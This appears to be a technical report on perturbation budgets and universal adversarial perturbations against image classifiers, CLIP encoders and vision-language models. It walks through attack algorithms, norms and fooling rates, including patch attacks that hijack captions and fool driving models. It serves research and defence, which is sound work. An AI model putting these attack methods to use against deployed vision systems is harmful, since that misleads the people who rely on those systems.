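# Perturbation budgets in adversarial attacks and what they reveal about learned representations

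## What a perturbation budget and a universal perturbation are

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier return the wrong label, according to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. If an attacker could change anything, they could paste a truck over the dog, and the label "truck" would then be correct. Most research therefore limits the size of the change, and this limit is called the perturbation budget.

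Most perturbations work on only one picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint pattern, added unchanged to many pictures, changes the label a classifier gives to most of them. Because a universal perturbation cannot depend on the details of any one picture, it looks like a promising source of evidence about what a classifier has learned in general. But an attack can find only patterns that fit its budget, and people set that budget by deciding how to measure a change and how much of it to allow.

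### Classifiers, pixels and three datasets

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The length of this list is the input dimension, d, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 image and 150,528 for a 224×224 image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant models, writes the classifier as a function f that turns d numbers into one score per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, and the attacker feeds the classifier x + δ in place of the image x. The attack succeeds if δ lies in Δ, the set of changes the budget permits, and the top-scoring class for x + δ differs from the correct label.

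Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32×32 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The version of ImageNet used for classification has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, which researchers usually crop to 224×224. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) mainly uses a smaller subset, ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 of the ImageNet classes into ten broad ones: dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, feline, truck, fruit, fungus and boat.

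### Three ways to measure a change

Suppose two attackers alter the same grey image, which has only four pixels with values from 0 to 255. One changes the pixels by 3, −4, 0 and 12, and the other by 7, −7, 7 and −7. Which change is bigger depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single number for its size.

| Norm | Rule | (3, −4, 0, 12) | (7, −7, 7, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
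| ℓ∞ | largest single change, ignoring sign | 12 | 7 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the summed squares | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 | √(4 × 49) = 14 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 | 28 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 10 rules out the first change and permits the second. An ℓ1 budget of 20 does the reverse.

For an image with two pixels, the set of permitted perturbations is a square under ℓ∞, a disc under ℓ2, and a diamond with its corners on the axes under ℓ1. With d values, these become a cube, a ball and a many-cornered diamond in d dimensions. Under ℓ∞, each value has its own limit, so an attacker can change all of them by the maximum at once. Under ℓ1, all the values share one budget, and moving one pixel by 12 uses as much of it as moving twelve pixels by 1. The values also share a budget under ℓ2, but concentrated changes use more of it, so moving one pixel by 12 uses as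 much as moving 144 pixels by 1. *SoK* (2020), a survey of provable defences, calls the ℓ1 norm Manhattan distance and the ℓ2 norm Euclidean distance.

A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which noise levels they could not perceive. They chose 16/255 for an ℓ∞ attack, 2 for an ℓ2 attack and 20 for an ℓ1 attack. These values span more than two orders of magnitude, although the experts judged all three imperceptible on the same kind of image.

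### Reading 8/255 and 10

Budgets are stated on one of two pixel scales. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most neural-network code divides these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is on the 0-to-1 scale and lets each value change by up to 8 of the original steps, or about 0.031, which is roughly 3% of the full range. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the 0-to-255 scale when they set an ℓ∞ budget of 10, which is 10/255, or about 0.039, on the 0-to-1 scale.

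Dividing by 255 works for all three norms, because dividing every entry of a list by 255 also divides its norm by 255. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) does this division automatically, so the measured size does not depend on how the image was stored. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ℓ2 budget of 2,000 becomes about 7.8. On the 0–255 scale, they report that the average ImageNet validation image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are each about 4% of the image's norm.

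| Dataset | Image size | d | Classes | Budgets on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 in Croce and colleagues; ℓ2 1.0 in Park and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 224×224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255 in Croce and colleagues; ℓ∞ 10/255 and ℓ2 7.8 in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| ImageNet-M10 | 224×224 | 150,528 | 10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 6.0 in Park and colleagues |

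ImageNet-M10 images have 49 times as many values to spread the perturbation over as CIFAR-10 images do, so the table's ℓ2 budget of 6.0 on ImageNet-M10 is not six times as generous as the budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

### What counts as success

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at one label that the attacker picked beforehand, say "bird".

The usual score for an untargeted attack is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) instead defines it as the share of perturbed images on which the prediction is incorrect. The two definitions differ on images that the model already gets wrong. If a classifier labels a husky as a wolf both before and after the perturbation, the image counts as fooled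 only under the second definition. The first definition also doesn't require knowing the true labels.

The targeted success rate of an attack is the share of perturbed images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. A perturbation with no effect has a fooling rate of 0%, but its targeted success rate is about 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes, because about a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. With 1,000 classes, that baseline falls to about 0.1%. A targeted success rate of 12% is therefore barely above the baseline on the ten-class ImageNet-M10 but well above it on full ImageNet.

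### One pattern for most images

To make an image-specific perturbation, the attacker solves a search problem for one image and starts again for the next. A universal perturbation takes one search, after which the attacker only has to add the result to each new image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined it by two conditions. With ε for the budget and ρ for a share of images chosen in advance, they are:

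1. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the perturbation is within the budget under the stated norm.
2. P[label of x + δ ≠ label of x] ≥ ρ, so the predicted label changes on at least a share ρ of the images x from the distribution.

Their notation can be slightly confusing because they use δ, which is the perturbation in this report, for the share of images that the perturbation may fail to fool. They write v for the perturbation and ξ for the budget. For a targeted universal perturbation, the second condition becomes, in this report's notation, that x + δ receives the target label on at least a share ρ of images.

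There is no natural cutoff for ρ, as Park and colleagues point out, so calling a perturbation "universal" means little without stating its fooling rate. In 2016 experiments on the ImageNet validation images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7% for six networks at the ℓ∞ budget of 10, and between 82.0% and 90.3% at the ℓ2 budget of 2,000. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the same ℓ∞ condition, but for models that match pictures with text, where success means a wrong match. It also adds a separate limit on word substitutions.

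Universality is an extra constraint besides the budget. Any universal perturbation is also a valid image-specific one for each image it fools, so at a given budget the best image-specific perturbations do at least as well, and they can be tailored to each image. There is a continuum between the two. An attacker optimises a perturbation over a sample of K images, called the base set. With K = 1 the perturbation is image-specific, and as K grows it has to work on more images at once.

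### Training against a budget

Defenders also use budgets in adversarial training, where they attack the model while training it and teach it the correct labels of the perturbed images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames this as a min-max problem. For an image x with correct label y, the maximum is the largest loss L(f_θ(x + δ), y) that any δ within the budget can cause, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average of this maximum over images. This produces a robust model, whereas a standard model is trained on ordinary images.

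The gain usually comes with lower accuracy on clean images. In 2021 experiments by Park and colleagues on ImageNet-M10, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with standard training correctly labelled 95.7% of clean test images and under 1% of attacked ones. The same network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 6.0 correctly labelled 86.7% of clean images and 59.8% of attacked ones.

### Why fix a budget at all

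The main reason for setting a perturbation budget is to avoid checking by eye whether each perturbed image still belongs to its original class, which is slow for thousands of images. A changed prediction is an error only if the true class has stayed the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state the assumption that makes this checking unnecessary, which is that small changes, under the chosen measure, do not alter the true class. If that holds, any prediction that differs from the original true label is an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) traces the practice of measuring errors within a norm limit to an early paper that had no security purpose and used the limit as an intuitive measure.

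A fixed budget also makes claims testable. If a developer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, a successful attack of size 1.4 refutes the claim, but one of size 3 does not. A shared budget also makes results comparable across years and laboratories. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking, published between 2018 and 2024 and all tested with the same attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Even so, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to norm-limited changes as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved.

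The assumption about true labels can fail. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19, about three times the budget that Park and colleagues use. With random noise of the same norm, the picture still shows a goldfinch. They also tested the assumption on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, where budgets are much larger. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, hand-made changes led people to read a different digit in 88% of cases. They also prove that building a distance measure that is always consistent with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

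The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is less than a tenth of an MNIST budget of 0.4, and perturbations within it mostly leave an image's correct label unchanged. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best robust model on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 and collected the 2,629 images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled these images, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. The model's answer may therefore not be a real error on about 7% of the test set. The study is small, and the share is probably lower for a standard model, because attacks on robust models seem especially likely to produce images that fool people.

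A small norm also does not guarantee that a perturbation is invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares perturbations of 8/255 with everyday edits using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which identical images score 0. The perturbations averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for a two-pixel crop and resize. The crop is harmless, but it can change pixel values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, which would put it over the norm limit. Distortion is obvious at larger budgets. In the images of *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.40 at 32/255.

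The more serious limitation for studying a model's features is that the budget determines in advance which patterns an attack can return. Suppose a classifier relies on the shape of a bird's head, and drawing or erasing a head takes an ℓ2 change of 15. An attack with a budget of 6.0 can then produce at most a faint version of that change, and may well return a quite different pattern that changes the scores more for the same ℓ2 change. A failed attack is also ambiguous. Croce and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation within a norm limit is computationally intractable in general, so researchers run a search and keep the best perturbation it finds. If a universal attack at 8/255 reaches a fooling rate of only 20%, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, and in either case we don't know what would happen at 16/255.

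## How an attack finds one pattern that works on most images

A 224×224 image has too many values for an attacker to try patterns one by one, so attackers use gradients. The loss gradient of an image is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If an image has gradient g, a small perturbation δ raises its loss by about g·δ, the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ.

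### What a shared pattern gives up

Suppose two images have only two pixel values each. The loss gradient is (1, 3) for image A and (1, −3) for image B, and the ℓ∞ budget is 1.

| Perturbation | Rise in loss on A | Rise in loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who treats the images separately uses (1, 1) on A and (1, −1) on B, and gains 4 on each. If the same pattern must work on both, the attacker can do no better than (1, 0), which gains 1 on each. The second pixel value affects the loss three times as much as the first, but in opposite directions on the two images. Requiring a single pattern rules out any change that raises the loss on some images and lowers it on others, however strong its effect on each. Universal attacks therefore work only if the gradients of real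 images partly agree, and it was not obvious in advance that they would.

All three perturbations in the table have the same average, so the average doesn't determine which is best. If a rise of 1 is enough to change either label, (1, 0) fools both images and (1, 1) fools one. If a rise of 4 is needed, (1, 0) fools neither and (1, 1) still fools one. Two sensible searches with the same budget can therefore return different patterns.

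The number of images also matters, because a pattern made from only a handful will contain a good deal that is peculiar to those images. For example, in a larger base set, the first entry of every gradient might be 1 and the second +3 or −3 at random. If we average the gradients of four images, the second entry of the average is typically about 1.5 in size, which is larger than the shared entry. With a hundred images, it is about 0.3.

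### One image at a time

The original algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never computes an average. It builds the pattern up from small pushes:

1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of training images. They used 10,000, ten from each ImageNet class.
2. Take the next image x. If x + δ already gets a different label from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, in ℓ2 norm, that gives x + δ + r a different label from x.
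4. Add r to δ and project the result back into the budget.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on the set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

Nobody knows how to solve step 3 exactly for a large neural network, so they used a fast approximate method called DeepFool. The projection in step 4 replaces δ with the closest pattern that the budget permits. For the two usual norms it is a one-line formula:

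- **ℓ2 (rescale):** δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)
- **ℓ∞ (clip):** δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε) for every entry i

The perturbation (3, −4, 0, 12) has an ℓ2 norm of 13. Under an ℓ2 budget of 6.5, the projection halves every entry to give (1.5, −2, 0, 6), which keeps the proportions of the pattern. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 5, the projection clips each entry to between −5 and 5, which can change the proportions. Here it changes only the last entry and gives (3, −4, 0, 5).

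Both the push that fools the network on one image and the projection can undo the success on an earlier image, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. It stops at the first pattern that reaches the target, which is not necessarily the smallest or most effective one. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images into five different orders, they got five different patterns for the same network, GoogLeNet. The patterns looked similar, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

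They also tried to remove the vulnerability by making ten patterns for a network called VGG-F and continuing its training with these patterns added to about half the images. A newly computed pattern then fooled the network on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%. A network evidently has many universal perturbations.

### The fooling rates of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the algorithm on six convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The table lists each network's fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. The last column shows how well each network's ℓ∞ pattern worked, unchanged, on the other five.

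| Network | ℓ2 = 2,000 | ℓ∞ = 10 | ℓ∞ pattern on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The patterns worked about as well on new images as on the images used to compute them. Fooling rates on the 10,000 training images and on the validation images never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The size of the change does not explain why the patterns worked, because random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only about 10% of images.

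Transfer between networks was more uneven. The rates were highest between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which share most of their design: each one's pattern fooled the other on about 73% of images. GoogLeNet's pattern fooled no other network on more than 46.2% of images. Still, every pattern fooled every network on at least 39% of images, so part of what the search found was common to all six designs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined which wrong labels GoogLeNet gave to perturbed images. They drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in a group led to one label, which they called a dominant label. An untargeted universal attack therefore seems to act almost like a targeted one, even though the algorithm doesn't specify a particular wrong label. The researchers guessed that dominant labels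 occupy large regions of the space of images.

More recent work suggests that the pattern also dominates activity inside the network. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measured how evenly activity spreads across the neurons of each layer. Clean and perturbed images had similar values in early layers, but in deep layers the values for perturbed images moved away from those for clean images and close to those for the pattern fed in by itself.

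In a 2016 experiment, the algorithm used only 500 training images, half as many as there are classes, to find a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images.

### Gradient descent on the average loss

Most later attacks drop the image-by-image pushes and optimise a single quantity. For an untargeted attack, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, write it as

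maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where yᵢ is the label that the model gives to the clean image xᵢ, so the attacker needs no true labels. Park and colleagues use the targeted version, in which the attacker minimises the average of L(f(x + δ), t) for a chosen label t. The procedure, called mini-batch projected gradient descent, is the same in both cases apart from the direction of the step:

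1. Start with a small or random δ.
2. Draw a batch of images from the base set and add the same δ to all of them.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to δ.
4. Move δ a short way along this gradient, uphill for an untargeted attack and downhill for a targeted one.
5. Project δ into the budget by rescaling or clipping, and draw the next batch.

Because every image in the batch shares δ, the gradient in step 3 is the average of the images' gradients. For example, if two images have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), so the attacker's update doesn't change the second pixel value.

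Park and colleagues chose this method because it is simple, and they wanted to study the patterns rather than reach the highest success rate. They used a step size of 2.0, batches of 128 or 256 images and at most 100 passes over the base set. Other settings gave similar results, as long as the first steps were neither tiny nor huge and the attack ran long enough. They also used projected gradient descent to make their image-specific perturbations, with ten steps of a third of the budget each. Using the same algorithm for both kinds of perturbation makes any difference between them more likely to come from universality than from the algorithm.

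The average loss is only a stand-in for the fooling rate. The usual loss has no upper limit, so the attacker can raise the average by making an already fooled image even more wrong, without fooling any others. Much of the research since 2017 has tried to get around problems like this.

Zhang and colleagues, for instance, deliberately make the task harder. Before each update of the pattern, they adjust the network's weights slightly to fit the current batch better, and then adjust the images to make them easier to classify correctly. They then change the pattern to raise the loss. The adjustments start small and grow over the course of the attack. The pattern therefore has to work on a range of slightly different networks and images, and in practice it works better on the original network too. But the attack is slower, taking 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes for plain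 gradient descent.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the method reached an average fooling rate of 95.9% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The figure they give for the 2016 algorithm is 82.5%. That is a modest gain for nine years of work, mostly because there was little room left. The differences are far larger when images are scarce, as their results for ResNet-152 at the same budget show:

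| Search | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One image at a time (2016 algorithm) | 18.0% | 57.4% |
| Plain gradient descent on the average loss | 18.9% | 90.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 83.9% | 92.9% |

With 500 images, the first two searches make ResNet-152 look fairly resistant to universal attacks, and the third shows that it is not.

The table's 57.4% fooling rate for the 2016 algorithm is well below the 84.0% that its inventors reported for the same network, budget and number of training images. For GoogLeNet with 500 images, Zhang and colleagues list 15.9%, compared with the original "more than 30%". Differences in implementation or in the number of passes could explain these gaps, but in any case a fooling rate measures the result of one run of a specific search.

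### Disturbing a hidden layer

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the pattern that most changes the output of one of the intermediate layers. They don't use the label in this search, but they expect a large change in that layer to grow through the later ones and result in a different label.

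Write h(x) for the values of the chosen layer. For a small perturbation,

h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x)δ,

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per hidden value and one column per pixel value. To disturb the layer on many images at once, the attacker solves

maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖_p = ε.

This is the same as stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix J and maximising ‖Jδ‖_q. The solution is called the (p, q)-singular vector of J. When p = q = 2, it is the ordinary leading singular vector. The number p determines which norm is used for the budget, and Khrulkov and Oseledets use p = ∞. The number q determines how the disturbances to the individual hidden values are combined. At q = 1 each disturbance counts in proportion to its size, while at large q the largest ones determine nearly all of the result.

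They find the vector with a version of the power method, which repeats four operations:

1. Multiply J by δ to get the disturbance u of every hidden value on every image.
2. Replace each entry uᵢ with sign(uᵢ)·|uᵢ|^(q−1), which gives large disturbances more weight when q is above 2.
3. Multiply by the transpose of J, which carries the result back to the pixels.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry and multiply by ε. (This is the form the step takes for p = ∞.)

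The last operation sets essentially every pixel value in the pattern to +ε or −ε, the largest changes the ℓ∞ budget allows. The matrix J would take up about 30 terabytes for 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, so Khrulkov and Oseledets never build it. They compute only its products with vectors, which standard deep-learning software can do in a fraction of a second. Because the approximation is linear, an attacker can rescale the finished pattern for a different budget.

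Unlike averaging, this search doesn't let opposite effects on different images cancel, because it counts a disturbance in either direction. If the gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3) are treated as the Jacobians of a layer with a single value, and q = 2, the pattern (1, 0) disturbs the two images by 1 each, for a total of 1² + 1² = 2. The pattern (1, 1) disturbs them by 4 and −2, for a total of 4² + (−2)² = 20. The singular vector therefore relies mostly on the second pixel value, which the average loss discards. A singular-vector pattern is direct evidence of what disturbs a layer, but only indirect evidence of what changes labels.

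With 64 images, q = 10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the 2016 algorithm on 128 images, it took about ten minutes and reached about 20%, while a singular vector computed from 32 images took about one minute and reached roughly 60%. The patterns also transferred well between networks. VGG-19's pattern fooled ResNet-50 on 47% of images, slightly more than the 44% for ResNet-50's own pattern.

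Layers close to the input generally gave better patterns, and the most disturbed layer was not the best one to attack. In VGG-19, the best pattern came from the second pooling layer, where the singular value (the size of the largest disturbance) was 785. A later convolutional layer had a singular value of 3,064, but its pattern fooled the network on only 52% of images.

The patterns look like regular textures full of short edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that several of them resemble images from a separate project that show what most strongly activates the units in an early, edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. They suggest that the attack works by adding many false edges to the image. This would also explain why the patterns transfer between classifiers, since nearly all image classifiers learn to detect edges. The explanation is plausible, and the perturbed images do visibly gain edges,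 but they judged the resemblance only by eye.

The pattern also depends on q, a parameter of the attacker's scoring rule. For the second pooling layer of VGG-19, raising q from 1 to 5 made the edges in the pattern clearer and increased the fooling rate, which peaked at roughly 63% when q was about 5. The network, layer and budget stayed the same, so at least some of the pattern's appearance comes from the scoring rule, and we should be careful about treating it as evidence of what the network has learned.

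### Patterns made without any images

If 16 images are nearly as good as 64, one may wonder whether the attacker needs images at all. Data-free attacks use none. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, describe an influential one from 2018, GD-UAP, which feeds the network random noise z plus the pattern δ and maximises

Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + δ)‖₂,

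where Aᵢ stands for the activations of layer i. The idea is close to that of the singular-vector attack, but the attacker drives up the activations themselves, in many layers at once, instead of the change in one layer.

Random noise contains no objects, and Lee and colleagues argue that this makes the patterns fit one network too closely. So they use the unfinished pattern as a source of images. They had noticed that networks assign different labels to different parts of a universal perturbation. DenseNet-121, for example, labelled one whole pattern "safe" but pieces cut out of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". At each step, they add noise to the current pattern, cut out ten random pieces, enlarge them to full size, and rotate, rescale or shuffle them. They then update the pattern to raise the activations on these pieces, giving extra weight to those whose predictions the pattern has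 changed least.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, this method had an average fooling rate of 90.0% on the five networks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, against 70.9% for GD-UAP. Attacks that use real images still do better on the network they optimise against. On ResNet-152, the best image-based attack in the comparison reached 94.0%, and the data-free attack reached 85.7%. The order often reverses on other networks. The data-free pattern optimised against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 88.6% of images, compared with 81.8% for the image-based pattern. The method is not entirely data-free, since Lee and colleagues used ImageNet training images to choose its settings. But the pattern itself is computed from the network's weights and random noise, so a search can find a universal perturbation without examples of the images to be fooled.

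### Vision transformers, CLIP encoders and vision-language models

All the networks so far are convolutional, and most of them date from 2015 or earlier. Newer systems often use vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Universal patterns made on one design can also fool the other, but less effectively. Zhang and colleagues made patterns on a transformer called ViT-B at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 and tested them on their five convolutional networks. The fooling rate averaged 54.6% and was 38.3% on ResNet-152. Patterns made with plain gradient descent averaged 40.5%.

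Many systems that handle both pictures and text use an image encoder from the CLIP family. A CLIP model turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to make them similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a picture, it picks the class description whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, therefore changed the objective to making the embedding of x + δ as different as possible from the embedding of x, on average over ImageNet pictures. The budget was ℓ∞ 12/255, and the attack clips the pattern after every step, as before.

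The researchers wanted the pattern to work on encoders they hadn't used to make it, so they averaged over models as well as images. Their largest pool held 64 CLIP encoders. At each step the attack uses 16 of them, chosen mainly because the pattern fools them least so far, with some preference for encoders the attack has rarely tried. They then tested the finished pattern on nine encoders from outside the pool, mostly transformers and some convolutional.

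Their success rate, unlike a fooling rate, is the relative fall in a model's score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The pattern scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 87.6% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the maximum, since a fall from 90% accuracy to the 10% of random guessing would count as 89%. A pattern made with a single encoder scored only 31.2% on ImageNet. Adding encoders to the pool makes the pattern depend less on the peculiarities of any one encoder, just as adding images to the base set makes it depend less on those of any one image.

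The same pattern also damaged four open vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. On a standard captioning test, the score fell by 64% for BLIP2, 53% for OpenFlamingo-3B, 30% for LLaVA-7B and 29% for MiniGPT-4. On one set of questions, MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4%. Huang and colleagues had not optimised the pattern against any of these models, so a direct attack could probably do much more damage. The models are small and several years old, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems of 2026.

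Some recent universal attacks limit the area of the change instead of its norm. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a captioning model with a vision transformer, by altering 7 of its 577 image patches, about 1.2% of the picture. Pixels in those patches can take any value, so the change is plainly visible and would exceed any of the ℓ∞ budgets above. Parekh optimised the patches on 20 photographs to make the model write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. On unseen photographs, the attack produced "pillow" in 98% of cases and "dough" in 86%. With three patches, the rates were 76% and 24%. Each test set had only 50 photographs, so a single photograph changes the rate by two percentage points.

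Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, also limit the area. They placed printed-style patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator. The bus-shelter patch took up 5–7% of the image's width when the car had to decide whether to brake. Instead of using gradients, they tried small random changes to the patch in both directions at each step and used the model's answers to estimate how to adjust it. Patches made for one of three driving models kept 73–91% of their success on the other two. Each patch is universal in a sense, because it has to work on many video frames from different distances, but the frames come from only two scenarios. This is a much weaker requirement than fooling a model on most of the 50,000 varied photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

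## How the choice of norm shapes the pattern

Two attacks on the same network, with the same images and loss, will produce different patterns if one has an ℓ2 budget and the other an ℓ∞ budget. Much of the difference comes from the geometry of the budget, and it appears even in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### The best change to a linear score

Suppose a classifier's score for a target class is linear, w·x, where wᵢ is the weight on input value xᵢ. Adding a perturbation δ raises the score by w·δ on every image, so the best universal perturbation is also the best image-specific one. The attacker only has to decide how to distribute the budget ε across the input values.

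Under ℓ∞, each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker should change every one by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives δ = ε·sign(w) and a gain of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁.

Under ℓ2, the first small change to any value uses little of the budget and each further increase uses more, so the best perturbation changes many values a little and the heavily weighted ones more. Each change is proportional to its weight: δ = ε·w/‖w‖₂, with a gain of ε‖w‖₂.

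Under ℓ1, each further increase in an input's perturbation uses as much of the budget as the first. The gain is therefore largest when the whole budget goes to the input with the largest absolute weight. That gain is ε times the absolute weight, or ε‖w‖∞.

All three gains follow the same rule. If the budget uses the ℓp norm, the largest possible gain is ε times the dual norm of w, which is the ℓp* norm with 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. For p between 1 and ∞, the best perturbation has entries proportional to

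sign(wᵢ)·|wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)).

The exponent is 1 at p = 2 and 2 at p = 1.5. As p approaches 1, it grows without limit, until only the largest weight matters. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and only the signs matter. The power method of Khrulkov and Oseledets applies this rule at the end of each round, so it keeps only the signs when p = ∞.

For example, let w = (4, 2, 1, 1), and let each norm have the smallest radius that permits the change (1, 1, 1, 1). The radii are then 1 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 4 for ℓ1.

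| Norm and radius | Best perturbation | Gain | Part of the gain from the first value | Effective number of changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 50% | 4 |
| ℓ2, 2 | (1.71, 0.85, 0.43, 0.43) | 2√22 ≈ 9.4 | 73% | 2.9 |
| ℓ1, 4 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 100% | 1 |

The last column is (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)². This equals the number of changed values when all changes have the same size, and is lower when a few are much larger than the rest.

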